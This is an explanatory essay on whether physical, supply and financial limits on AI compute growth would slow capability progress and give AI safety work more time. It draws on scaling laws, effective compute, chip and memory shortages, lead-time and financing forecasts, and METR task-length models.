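# Do compute limits on AI progress buy time for safety?

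## Two limits on AI progress and the argument about time

Progress in artificial intelligence comes mainly from more computing power and better ideas about how to use it. Either can run short. Chips, data centres and power stations take years and a great deal of money to build, and researchers may find a missing idea next month or not for decades.

People who study the risks of advanced AI care about which shortage comes first. One argument is that today's methods need ever more computing power, that the supply cannot keep growing at its recent pace, and that progress will therefore slow and give safety researchers more time. This argument combines several claims that rest on quite different evidence.

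### Compute, scaling laws and paradigms

Researchers call computing power "compute" and count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In the 2024 interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, the podcaster Daniel Filan explains one FLOP as a computer adding or multiplying two numbers.

An AI company uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces the model. A program feeds text to a neural network, compares the network's predicted next word with the actual one, slightly adjusts the network's billions of parameters (its internal numbers), and repeats this trillions of times. Researchers use experimental compute to test ideas before committing to a big training run. Inference compute runs the finished model for users.

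The final training run, which produces the released model, makes up a small part of spending on research compute. In a study for the research group Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with 9.6% going to final runs. The shares were 22.6% and 12.3% at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the actual operations because experiments leave chips idle more often. OpenAI also spent $1.8 billion on inference that year, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. A shortage of compute therefore limits experiments as well as training runs.

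A scaling law describes how results change with compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how a language model's loss, a number for how badly it predicts text, changes as the model grows. Loss fell as a power law in model size, data and training compute, and some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), points out that loss in the 2020 results falls roughly as compute to the power −0.05, so halving it takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. OpenAI raised training compute about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and got one clear step in quality each time.

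Loss doesn't directly measure usefulness, but scores on many tests have also risen steadily with each tenfold increase in training compute, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026. This pattern supports the argument about time. If each step takes a constant multiple of the compute used for the one before, steady progress needs exponential growth in compute, and anything that slows that growth also slows progress unless something else makes up the difference.

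Algorithmic progress can make up for limited compute by improving methods so that the same performance takes less of it. In a well-known example from research on scaling laws, Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that developers had been making their models too large and giving them too little text. They found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion as the compute budget grows. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. It used the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion, but four times the data, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

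A paradigm is a basic way of building AI, within which people make smaller improvements. The boundaries between paradigms are partly a matter of taste. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer, the network design behind today's language models (2017), chatbots that learn from human feedback (2022) and models that reason at length before they answer (2024). Each later one developed within those before it. Here, the current paradigm means large language models that learn first from text and then by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to a correct answer or a finished task.

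### Effective compute

To put hardware and method on one scale, researchers use a quantity called effective compute. If C is physical compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods stretch each operation, then

effective compute = A × C.

If C grows 4-fold a year and A grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave Filan the figures for C and A in 2024, and 80,000 Hours still uses them.

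If the growth of compute slows by half, the growth of effective compute falls by only 28%. Sevilla advises measuring such growth in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, because growth factors can then be added instead of multiplied. A 4-fold increase is 0.60 orders of magnitude and a 3-fold increase is 0.48, for a total of 1.08 a year. Halving the 0.60 leaves 0.30, which is a doubling. Effective compute then grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year, or 0.78 orders of magnitude. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 3.9 years instead of 2.8.

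That calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the old rate. They may slow down too, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need compute. If the growth of A halves as well, effective compute grows by the square root of 12, or about 3.5-fold a year, and the thousandfold gain takes 5.6 years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) bases its forecasts on a link of this kind between compute and algorithmic progress. The 3.9-year and 5.6-year estimates differ only because of different assumptions about algorithms, and much of the disagreement over compute limits is about those assumptions.

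The inputs are also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives growth of about 5-fold a year for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models, and 2- to 6-fold for algorithmic efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a deliberately conservative estimate of 10-fold a year for the two combined. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the best guess for A alone is 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and much of the gain may come from better data rather than from algorithms themselves. If A does grow 10-fold a year, halving the growth of compute reduces effective growth by only 19%. Epoch AI also warns that the product A × C is a simplification, because it assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Some methods save far more in large runs than in small ones, so A partly depends on C, and slower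 hardware growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

### Scaling-limited and conceptually limited progress

Progress is scaling-limited when its pace depends on how fast compute and the engineering around it can grow. It is conceptually limited when it depends on ideas nobody has had yet, however much compute is available. A field can be anywhere between these two extremes.

Scaling-limited progress looks from outside like steady returns to spending. A company raises its budget, gets roughly the improvement expected from the scaling curve, and asks its investors for more money. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that companies love scaling because it is a "very low-risk way of investing your resources". When progress is conceptually limited, large budgets produce little, perhaps for years,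 until someone finds the missing idea and results jump.

The two limits are harder to tell apart than this suggests. In a 2010 talk, Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman made much the same distinction between AI limited by hardware and AI limited by software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. He took this as a sign that the field lacked inventions. Sutskever, however, says that in the 1990s, part of the same period, people had pretty good ideas but lacked the computers to show that they worked. Both explanations fit a long stretch of disappointing results.

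Sutskever thinks the balance has since tipped back towards ideas. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He adds that researchers have needed little hardware to prove important ideas, pointing out that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips. Patel reasonably replied that the transformer won out because people kept validating it at ever larger scales, and that a lab with fifty promising ideas needs compute to learn which is the next transformer.

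### The argument in six premises

The argument about time belongs near the scaling-limited end of the range, because a limit on compute can only slow progress that depends on compute. *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI*, published on 20 November 2024 by the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, makes the argument unusually explicit. It responded to press reports that new models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed their makers. The Center doubted the reports, since no company had disclosed how much extra data and compute its disappointing model had received. If the reports were right, it argued, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably arrive in the mid-2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. The Center called this "delay, not cancellation" and urged Congress to use the years to pass safety legislation.

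The Center gave no calculation for those seven years or so, and hardly needed one, since its aim was to stop readers from relaxing. The slowdown it considered did not come. By autumn 2026, 80,000 Hours reports, AI had solved hundreds of important mathematical problems, and the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person more than 16 hours, at a 50% success rate. The length of such tasks had been doubling every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of newly sold AI chips surged in 2023 and has grown more slowly since 2024, by about 2.5-fold a year. Capabilities have therefore grown faster over the past two years even though hardware growth slowed. This does not refute the argument, but it is a reason to examine each of its claims separately.

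For the conclusion to follow in full, six things have to be true:

1. The growth of compute will slow.
2. Capability will slow with it.
3. Better algorithms will not make up the loss.
4. No stored-up hardware will produce a jump.
5. No new paradigm will escape the limit.
6. Safety work will use the time.

Any one of the six claims can be false even if the other five are true. How long the delay lasts depends on the claims about compute, capability and algorithms. Whether it ends abruptly depends on those about hardware and paradigms, and whether it does any good depends on the claim about safety work.

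The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it, which would push a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. But compute might keep growing without a slowdown, because large revenues could pay for faster building. Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while one to two years is more typical. A slowdown would also give no extra time for safety work if it began only after the dangerous systems existed.

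Capability may also keep growing at the same pace when the supply of compute slows, because companies can move chips from other uses into training. Epoch AI expected that frontier laboratories could keep raising training compute fivefold a year for another year or two this way. Moving chips stops helping once a company uses all of them for training.

Faster algorithmic progress could also offset slower compute growth. In the worked example, if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, A would have to grow 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold to restore the old pace. AI that does AI research might achieve that even if human researchers could not. 80,000 Hours expects the decisive period to be between about 2028 and 2032. It estimates that if growth in both compute and the research workforce slows sharply by then, progress that used to take two years could take five to seven.

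A long delay can still end badly. If research stalls for want of an idea while factories keep making chips, there will be a hardware overhang, a stock of machines ready to run the idea as soon as someone has it. Sandberg warned that such a breakthrough would leave little time to make the systems safe. Even without idle machines, a new paradigm could need so little compute that the limits would buy no time. Alexander thinks a new paradigm would spread fast. He argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, which the industry has already done.

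Finally, the extra time may be wasted. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models compute as a fixed total divided among serving customers, capability research and safety research, so more for one leaves less for the others. Large safety experiments then compete for scarce chips with the products that pay for those chips. Doubling the calendar time could therefore produce much less than twice the safety work.

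## What limits the growth of compute, and when

The argument that compute limits buy time for safety assumes that the growth of compute will slow. It will slow at some point, because nothing can grow 4-fold a year forever, but people disagree about what will slow it and when. Physics limits how much computing a chip can do per joule of electricity and how large a single training run can get. Companies also need chips, memory, electricity and buildings, which take time to produce, and investors willing to pay for them. Chips probably won't reach the physical limit on their efficiency for more than ten years, but memory is already scarce.

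### The energy cost of an operation

Nearly all processors today use CMOS, a technology in which a transistor loses most of its stored energy as heat each time it switches. Physics sets a minimum for that heat. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is a few times 10⁻²¹ joules.

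In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) started from this minimum and added the extra energy a working chip needs. A transistor that stored a bit with so little energy would be unreliable, so they allowed 10 to 100 times more. They estimated that multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes a circuit of about 300 transistors, of which about 30 switch, and let that number rise to 3,000 to cover control circuits. They also added the energy for charging the wires between transistors, which probably accounts for most of the power chips use today. Their central estimate of the maximum efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to the same precision, that is 207 times the efficiency of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022.

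The estimate's standard deviation is a factor of five in each direction, so the ceiling could easily be 40 or 1,000 times the H100. The date is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives the recent improvement in energy efficiency as both 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years, but at 40% a year efficiency would double in about two years. At these rates, a 207-fold gain takes 16 to 21 years, which puts the ceiling around 2038 to 2043.

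Compute could keep growing after that, but electricity use would have to grow in proportion. Electricity is now a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 sold for $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity over five years. As chips get cheaper, electricity makes up a larger share of the cost, and computing can't cost less than the energy it uses.

The ceiling applies only to today's kind of chip. Ho and colleagues left out analog chips, optical connections and reversible computing, which recovers the energy in a transistor instead of losing it as heat. Even ordinary chips have a lot of room to improve. According to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), today's training uses many orders of magnitude more energy than the Landauer minimum, and the losses come from idle hardware, memory traffic and cooling. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a survey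 of AI hardware, also finds that fetching data from memory outside the chip accounts for most of the energy and delay in both training and inference.

### Moving data between chips

The same need to move data sets a nearer limit on training runs. A large run divides its work among many thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. An H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so it works efficiently only on large blocks of numbers. Spreading a model over more chips gives each chip a smaller block, so the chips spend more time waiting for data.

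In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled how data movement limits a three-month training run on the hardware of the time. They found that efficiency starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP. Beyond that point a company can still train faster by adding chips, but it gets less from each one. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, extra chips stop helping.

This second figure comes from the minimum time needed to update a model's parameters. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs 400 matrix multiplications per update, one after another. Each takes at least 9 microseconds, including the time for chips to communicate, so an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds however many chips share the work. That allows at most about 2.2 billion updates in three months. At 4 million tokens (words or parts of words) per update, the model can train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens.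 The research behind Chinchilla suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, so this is enough data for a model with about 4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

The limit grows with the square of the training time and of the number of tokens per update, so doubling either quadruples the largest possible run. Cutting the delays tenfold raises the limit a hundredfold, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph don't expect much more than that from better hardware. The number of tokens per update is the bigger unknown. Adding tokens helps until the direction of each step is precise enough, and nobody knows where that point lies for much larger models. On optimistic assumptions, the limit rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a run of that size would use more energy than the world does in a year.

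At the growth rate of 2024, companies would have reached training runs of 10²⁸ FLOP in about three years, or late 2027. Construction seems to have kept to that schedule. The largest training run of known size, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. Data on closed models has been thin since early 2025, however, so data centres are a better guide. The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, which has held the record for size, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. Running at 40% of full speed, it could do about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, a site able to do 10²⁸ FLOP in three months would follow about 15 months after New Carlisle reached the equivalent of 700,000 H100s.

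Newer hardware has probably raised the threshold at which efficiency falls. The 2024 model assumed servers with eight chips joined by fast links, while Nvidia's current racks join 72. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the specialised links already on sale in 2024 could raise the threshold to about 10³⁰ FLOP. The limit applies only to a single training run, so a company can still use any number of chips for separate experiments or for serving customers.

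### Chips, memory and electricity

For now, companies run short of parts long before they reach a physical limit. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips. It depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. Epoch AI says this memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on AI chips in late 2025, and a Micron executive described the gap between supply and demand as the largest in 25 years in the industry.

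The shortage was very uneven. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor, but only about 12% of the most advanced chip-making capacity. When memory and packaging catch up, factories can make many more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and computers. After that one-time shift, growth depends on new factories. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects ASML to be the main constraint by 2030 and also foresees an enormous memory shortage.

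Patel doesn't think electricity will hold back growth in the United States, though demand is large. By late 2025 the world's AI data centres had a power capacity of tens of gigawatts, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. The computing that chips do per watt and per dollar improves each year at roughly the same rate. A dollar spent on chips therefore needs about as much electricity as it did before, and power use grows about as fast as spending.

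Public opposition could make electricity and land harder to get. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues reported in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* in August 2026 that many communities had protested against data centres over environmental damage, electricity prices and water use. They expected the issue to matter in the American midterm elections that November. A good site is hard to replace, because it comes with permits and a large power connection that may have taken years to arrange. But if a town turns away a data centre, the owner can install the chips somewhere else. Local opposition is therefore more likely to delay growth than to stop it, unless many places refuse at once.

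### Lead times

The lead-time model that Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho published at Epoch AI in September 2025 turns these shortages into a forecast. It starts with investors. One economic model, GATE, implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI at once, but when Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief. Edelman and Ho expect investors to pay for perhaps a tenfold expansion, see what it earns, and then decide about the next one. Each round has to wait for companies to build the new capacity and put it to use, and bigger projects take longer:

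| What the developer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

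The lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, which is 10,000 times as much. From this they estimate that each tenfold increase adds a year. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Applying their estimate to OpenAI, they move the projected date of the trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

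The five-year delay is less well supported than the table. A trillion dollars is about 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year per tenfold increase would delay the cluster by about two years. Edelman and Ho get five because they let the delays accumulate, but they don't give a formula. Near the end of the article, they put the effect at 8 months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and they accept that it might be only 4 months.

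They name several ways to build faster. Companies can open a large site in phases, apply for permits before they have the money, or rely on a government to pay for everything in advance, as in the Manhattan Project. Their main example, xAI's Colossus, was built in 122 days, but it shortened only the lead time for a data centre. A new chip factory in the United States has typically taken about two and a half years to build, not counting permits. Very large data centres are slow to build too. Meta's Hyperion site, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

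So far, spending on compute has sped up. According to *Epoch AI's Our latest work*, by November 2026 OpenAI's spending was growing 3-fold a year and Anthropic's 4-fold. Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. This counts against the model, which assumed 2.2-fold growth for OpenAI even before longer lead times slowed it. But it doesn't refute the model, because the longest lead times apply to investments of around $300 billion, and no AI developer had reached that scale.

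### The shortage of 2026

Companies already want more compute than they can get. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still fail to meet demand. The hourly price of using an AI chip rose about 30% between the start of the year and May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At the higher price, a fixed research budget buys about 23% less compute.

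Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both the supply of AI computing power and the demand for it. For supply, it calculates how fast the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, a large open model. With 8,000 tokens of input per request, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 128,000, as in long programming jobs, they could produce only 500 million. For demand, it estimates that if all the software engineers worldwide who use AI every day used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could easily meet that demand with short inputs but might not with long ones.

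The growth rates are further apart. Supply of this kind was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens that Google and the industry as a whole process was growing about tenfold. The comparison is imperfect, because much of the growth in tokens may come from small models that need few chips. Rising prices and Anthropic's cuts to customers' quotas at busy hours are more direct evidence of a shortage.

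Supply can keep growing during a shortage. The computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, which is slow only compared with the roughly 6-fold growth of 2023. In October 2026 Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Sales of Google's own chips suggest growth isn't slowing. In *Epoch AI's Data Insights*, Somala and You estimate that Broadcom, which supplies those chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

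Growth in the world's total stock of AI compute has also slowed somewhat. The stock grew about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 on Epoch AI's earlier estimate, and 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 on a slightly different measure. Over that year the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Agents work through long tasks, so a chip's usefulness to them depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do especially well on this combined measure, and supplied about 73% of the capacity for agents but only half of the peak computing power. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the details in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that one Nvidia GB300 chip does the work of eight older H200s, although in a test on a real model it reached only about half the calculated speed. Epoch AI expects the next generation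 to improve on this by only 2.2-fold, so the capacity for agents will probably grow more slowly.

### A larger share of the world's chips

OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world's total has grown, which was possible because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. This was only 10–15% of the AI compute in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and services for other cloud customers.

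A company can therefore get more compute by taking over chips that someone else was using, which doesn't increase the world's total. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

This kind of growth has an end. Suppose two companies together hold 20% of the world's AI compute and increase their holdings 4-fold a year, while the world's total increases 3-fold. Each year their share grows by a factor of 4/3, so after t years it is

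share = 20% × (4/3)^t.

The share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years, reaches 80% in just under five, and would pass 100% after about five years and seven months. Before then, either the companies' growth has to slow to the world's rate or the world's growth has to speed up. If four or five companies all grow this fast, they reach the limit sooner.

The first effect would be mild. If growth fell from 4-fold to 3-fold a year, the rate would drop by about a fifth, measured in orders of magnitude. If the world's total compute were by then growing only 2.5-fold a year, the rate would drop by a third. Epoch AI calculates that for the companies to keep their old pace, industry spending on AI infrastructure would have to more than double every year, even with chips getting about 30% more cost-effective annually. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, annual doubling would take it to $4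 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the whole economy.

AI progress would continue even if companies stopped raising their spending, because they would still buy chips every year and could use them to train new models. Suppose the world's stock of compute has been tripling every year, so two thirds of it is less than a year old. Spending then stays flat, while each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. If no one retires old chips, the stock still grows by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third. After three years it is about 4.5 times as large, a severe slowdown from the 27 times it would have reached at the old pace.

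### Money and the slowdown after 2028

Whether spending stops growing depends on investors, who were still eager in 2026. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) studies an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Lenders provided nearly $50 billion for it, much of that before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. Apollo, an investment firm, led a group that committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. A separate company buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. Five other companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres.

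Broadcom promised lenders it would cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of the loan that Broadcom backed. They asked for 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it didn't back, though they would also be repaid last on that part. So investors do lend before they see returns, contrary to what Edelman and Ho assumed, but most want a richer company to share the risk.

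The richer companies have limits too. *Epoch AI's AI data centers* includes a June 2026 estimate that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to fund further growth through borrowing, reserves or higher revenue. The size of the world economy also limits spending. Total spending on AI infrastructure was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output, and the biggest spenders were raising their budgets by about 70% a year. If the total grew at that rate until 2030, it would exceed 8% of today's world output.

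Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) forecasts the cost of the largest system for training a single model. That cost was $4–5 billion in 2024 and would reach $22–28 billion in 2026, at a site in Abilene, Texas, growing about 2.35-fold a year. At that pace, it would reach $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought investors might pay $140 billion, but not $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

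Once spending stops rising, the compute of the largest system grows only as fast as chips improve in performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4-fold a year. The earlier rate was 3.55-fold. At these rates, training systems become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes 22 years, until about 2050. Nesov adds that text to train on will run short at about the same time, so the later increase would also be worth less.

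Readers questioned the forecast of 22 years. One argued that if Nvidia's customers stopped raising their budgets, its large profit margins would shrink and chips would get cheaper. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of the cost of a system, and that removing them altogether would save only 2.8 years. The same reader expected factory output to keep growing about 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve about 1.2-fold a year. At the combined rate of 1.56-fold a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Under either forecast, compute would grow much more slowly than it does now.

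The timing is more doubtful, because Nesov's forecast depends on AI not earning enough to pay for further growth. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. A $140 billion system in 2028 would cost about a seventh of the world's 2026 spending on AI infrastructure, so investors can probably afford it. A $770 billion system in 2030 would cost about three quarters of that spending, which is hard to imagine for one company unless revenue and total investment both keep growing very fast.

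## How slower compute growth delays capability

If compute growth slows around 2028, how much time that buys depends on how closely capability follows compute. In a November 2025 model by Whitfill and colleagues, their growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast.

### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

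They measure capability by time horizon, a scale devised at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that shows the agent's chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon comes from the same curve and is always shorter.

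A time horizon of two hours describes how hard a task the agent can manage, and the agent usually finishes it several times faster than a person would. The measure covers only tasks like METR's, which are self-contained and have results a computer can check. METR bases its task times on people who are new to each task, so an employee who already knew the project would often be quicker.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon and estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. From 2019 to 2025, the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues compared this trend with OpenAI's research and development compute, which they reconstructed from the company's tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They found that this compute also grew exponentially, at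 nearly the same rate.

### From compute to time horizon

In the model, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, where C now counts training compute alone:

Y = F(A × C).

F can be any smooth function. Now suppose effective compute rises by 1% and the time horizon rises by γ percent as a result. The number γ (gamma) measures how much capability a little more effective compute buys. Measured in orders of magnitude,

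growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

Experimental compute, E, matters through its effect on A, for which the model borrows a standard equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which algorithms improve. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster they improve when researchers run more experiments. If λ is less than 1, doubling the experiments gives less than double the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas get to find as the easy ones run out. Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional growth of A depends on E^λ divided by A^β, so the better the algorithms already are, the more experiments it takes to improve them by another 10%.

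If experimental compute grows steadily, the growth of A settles at a steady rate as well. When algorithms improve too quickly, A^β outgrows E^λ and progress slows down. When they improve too slowly, the opposite happens. The two balance when

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

With compute growing as fast as it does now, half of any gap from this steady rate closes within months, so the model ignores the adjustment. It also assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total R&D compute, which makes C and E grow at the same rate as the total. Putting the pieces together gives

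growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

The effect of slower compute growth depends on whether the multiplier is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is, because time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. That makes F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute then halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because training compute grows half as fast and, a little later, algorithms improve half as fast.

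They estimate γ at about 0.454, so with fixed algorithms, ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. For λ/β they use 0.95, an earlier estimate for OpenAI that assumes research staff grows along with compute. At that value, a tenfold increase in experiments and staff makes algorithms about 9 times as efficient. If training compute also grows tenfold, the time horizon becomes 7.7 times as long. Measured in doublings, slightly more than half of that gain comes directly from training compute, and the rest comes from better algorithms.

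### Why longer and more reliable work is delayed more

METR counts a month of work as about 167 hours. Going from 16-hour tasks to month-long ones therefore takes 3.4 doublings of task length, or about 24 months at seven months per doubling. If the growth rate of compute halves at the start, each doubling takes 14 months and the same progress takes about 47 months.

The same slowdown causes a shorter delay when progress is already faster. At one doubling every four months, reaching the same capability level takes 14 months at full speed and 27 at half speed, so the delay is 13 or 14 months instead of nearly 24.

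In practice the slowdown would start some way into the future and would prolong only the progress still to be made by then, so harder milestones would be delayed more. For example, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only 70 minutes at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Reaching a month of work from there required 3.8 more doublings at 50% reliability and 7.2 at 80%. On the trend of one doubling every seven months, those take 27 and 50 months.

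If the growth rate of compute halves in early 2028, two years after that release, month-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive only 3 months late, because the remaining 3 months of progress take 6. At 80% reliability, the remaining 26 months of progress take 52, so the milestone arrives more than two years late.

### The forecast from OpenAI's plans

For their forecast, Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's future compute from the company's own spending projections up to 2030, which the news site The Information had reported in September 2025. They assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate, and that the computing power a dollar buys would keep improving as it had since 2018. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

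With slower compute growth, AI is forecast to complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the old trend implies. The old trend would reach the 50% milestone only a year or two after 2028, so a four-year delay means that capability growth has fallen to well under half its old rate. The forecast therefore describes a severe slowdown, and it is meant mainly as an illustration.

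The delay could be even longer if compute adds less capability at higher levels, so that γ falls. When the model allows for this, slower compute growth delays AI's ability to do even week-long tasks by seven years, compared with two in the main version. But the main forecast overstates the delay if each successive doubling of the time horizon gets easier. METR (2026) notes that there is a good argument for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point, since a fully general AI could complete tasks of any length.

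### The evidence that compute drives the trend

Time horizon and compute rose together for seven years, but that can't show that one caused the other. OpenAI's staff and many other things also grew exponentially over those years. If compute growth never changes, no one can tell from the trend alone what a change would do. The model's causal claim comes from its equations.

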